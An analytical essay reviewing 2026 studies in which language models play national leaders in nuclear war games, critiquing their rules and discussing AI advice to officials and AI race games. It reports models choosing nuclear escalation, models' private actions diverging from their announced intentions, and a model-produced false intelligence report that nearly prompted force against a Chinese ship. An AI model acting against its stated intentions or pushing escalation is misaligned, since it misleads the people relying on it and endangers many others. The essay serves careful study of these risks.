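Since no two states have fought a nuclear war, strategists have long used war games to study how one might start. Some researchers now have language models play the leaders. In the most widely reported study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines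 of 12 to 20 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic one to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the other ten from hinting at nuclear use to destroying the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

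GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude reliably did what it had announced when little was at stake, but most of its actions at the nuclear level went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, which learned to predict its restraint. It won six of its eight games with deadlines by escalating late, after its rivals had started predicting restraint. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

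News reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21. Payne's paper gives this figure for games in which a model chose an action at or above level 450, a limited nuclear strike. But two of the options above 450 are only threats, so a game could count as nuclear use without any explosion. The paper also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure in a similar sense.

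The next table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances. Each model played twelve games against the other models and one against itself, which counts as two appearances because it played both sides.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
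| Threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

One choice was enough for a game to count. The paper's figures imply that at most about 11 per cent of the roughly 650 individual choices were at level 450 or higher. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation represented accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

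The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the higher level gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. If only one side launched an all-out attack, it could win before the other had another turn. Only a simultaneous launch counted as mutual destruction. The game therefore left out the second strike, which makes waiting safe in deterrence theory. In one scenario, the models were also told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction".

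However, the rules did not force escalation. In the one game outside the 95 per cent, GPT-5.2 played itself for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, because opponents stepped down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. But every game started in a crisis, with one side already cast as the aggressor, so deterrence had no chance to prevent one. Making a rival step down is compellence, which Schelling expected to be harder than deterrence. Achen and Snidal criticised historical case studies for the same weakness.

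Payne also finds support for Schelling's ideas in how the models reasoned about commitment and reputation. This is weak evidence for the theory because, as Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, models learn from the published literature on nuclear strategy, in which Schelling is a central author. They suspect that this literature also makes models escalate, because it contains much more about threats than about ending a war or accepting defeat.

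### How much the setting matters

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found sudden, unpredictable escalation in older models. Later work suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and none chose nuclear use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

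Models' responses also depend on wording. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. A model's refusal in one setting is therefore poor evidence that it will show restraint in another.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe war games they ran with AI models at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The models found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goals set in a game may cause the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. The models could also write their own moves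 instead of choosing from a list, which may have affected the results.

The problem persists in more realistic scenarios. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated conflicts, including one over Taiwan. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay says exercises with human players support this finding. But he gave the model insights from human war games, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

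All these studies show how particular models respond to particular instructions. They can reveal that a model is inconsistent or easily swayed, which is useful to know before a government relies on it. But a model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed, so its choices are weak evidence of whether fear of retaliation would restrain Xi Jinping or an American president.

### Advising is different from deciding

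Singer's main objection to such studies is that no government will let a model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. American law calls for a human in the loop, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up control. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

That is a good argument against treating Payne's results as a forecast. It applies less to models that influence the information leaders receive. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report that falsely said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military planned to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.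 According to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

In this incident, humans kept control of every decision, yet they nearly used force against a nuclear power because of a model's error. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, overstates the danger by treating the incident as a narrow escape from catastrophe, since boarding one ship need not have led to war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI may amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. A model that supplied arguments for whatever a leader already wanted to do would worsen the bias that Lebow and Stein described.

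Singer shares some of these concerns, and thinks AI makes war more likely by encouraging arms races, confusing leaders and leaving them less time to decide. He also expects leaders to see AI as all-or-nothing. China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many nuclear warheads, but few leaders would feel safe with 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability. If Singer is right, leaders may race even where a modest capability would protect them.

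### What human players do

People also escalate in war games. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that a 1983 American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Nuclear use in Payne's games therefore doesn't show that models are more warlike than people. That requires a direct comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, attempted one by giving national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. But the game had no nuclear options, and the models were older than those in Payne's games.

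A few games deal with the AI race itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes one that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Players representing governments and companies spend a research budget to advance through a "technology tree", which shows which advances depend on others. They also propose policies, and the game tracks their military, cyber and diplomatic power. The people who ran the games report that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. The results resemble those of MIRI's tabletop exercises, in which sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither.

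Such games can reveal moves and misunderstandings that a model with two players and four payoffs leaves out. They can't show how often these would occur in reality. The organisers ran the race game in different ways, and because they discussed it with each other, their impressions are not independent. Players also know that nobody will die. Even the International Crisis War Game, which used experts in nuclear and cyber policy, had a scripted opponent. *Wargames as Data* (2023) notes that this mutes the consequences of players' actions.

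### What would settle the point

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model. Some runs would give the model a goal, and others would let it choose its own. The model would write its own moves in some runs and pick from a list in others. Researchers should also vary the scoring, so that in some runs a nuclear attack always brings ruinous retaliation. If escalation then disappeared, Payne's result would mostly reflect the game's rules. If it continued, the models would be poor advisers in any crisis.

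Researchers could test how a language model's advice affects officials by giving teams of experienced officials the same crisis, with half the teams advised by a model and half by human analysts. Both kinds of adviser would sometimes pass on a false report like the one about the Chinese ship. The results would show whether officials catch a model's errors as often as a person's, and whether a model's advice makes them more willing to use force. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, so researchers can recruit suitable people.

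The most useful game for studying the AI race would randomly vary whether a rival can credibly threaten sabotage and how well each side can see the other's progress. If experienced players ignored credible threats whenever they were under pressure to win, the psychological critique would apply to MAIM as well. The best historical evidence would come from archives. Historians would need to look for crises, and also for occasions when a government considered an attack but decided against it, and find out whether fear of retaliation was the reason. Chinese records would be especially valuable, but most are closed.
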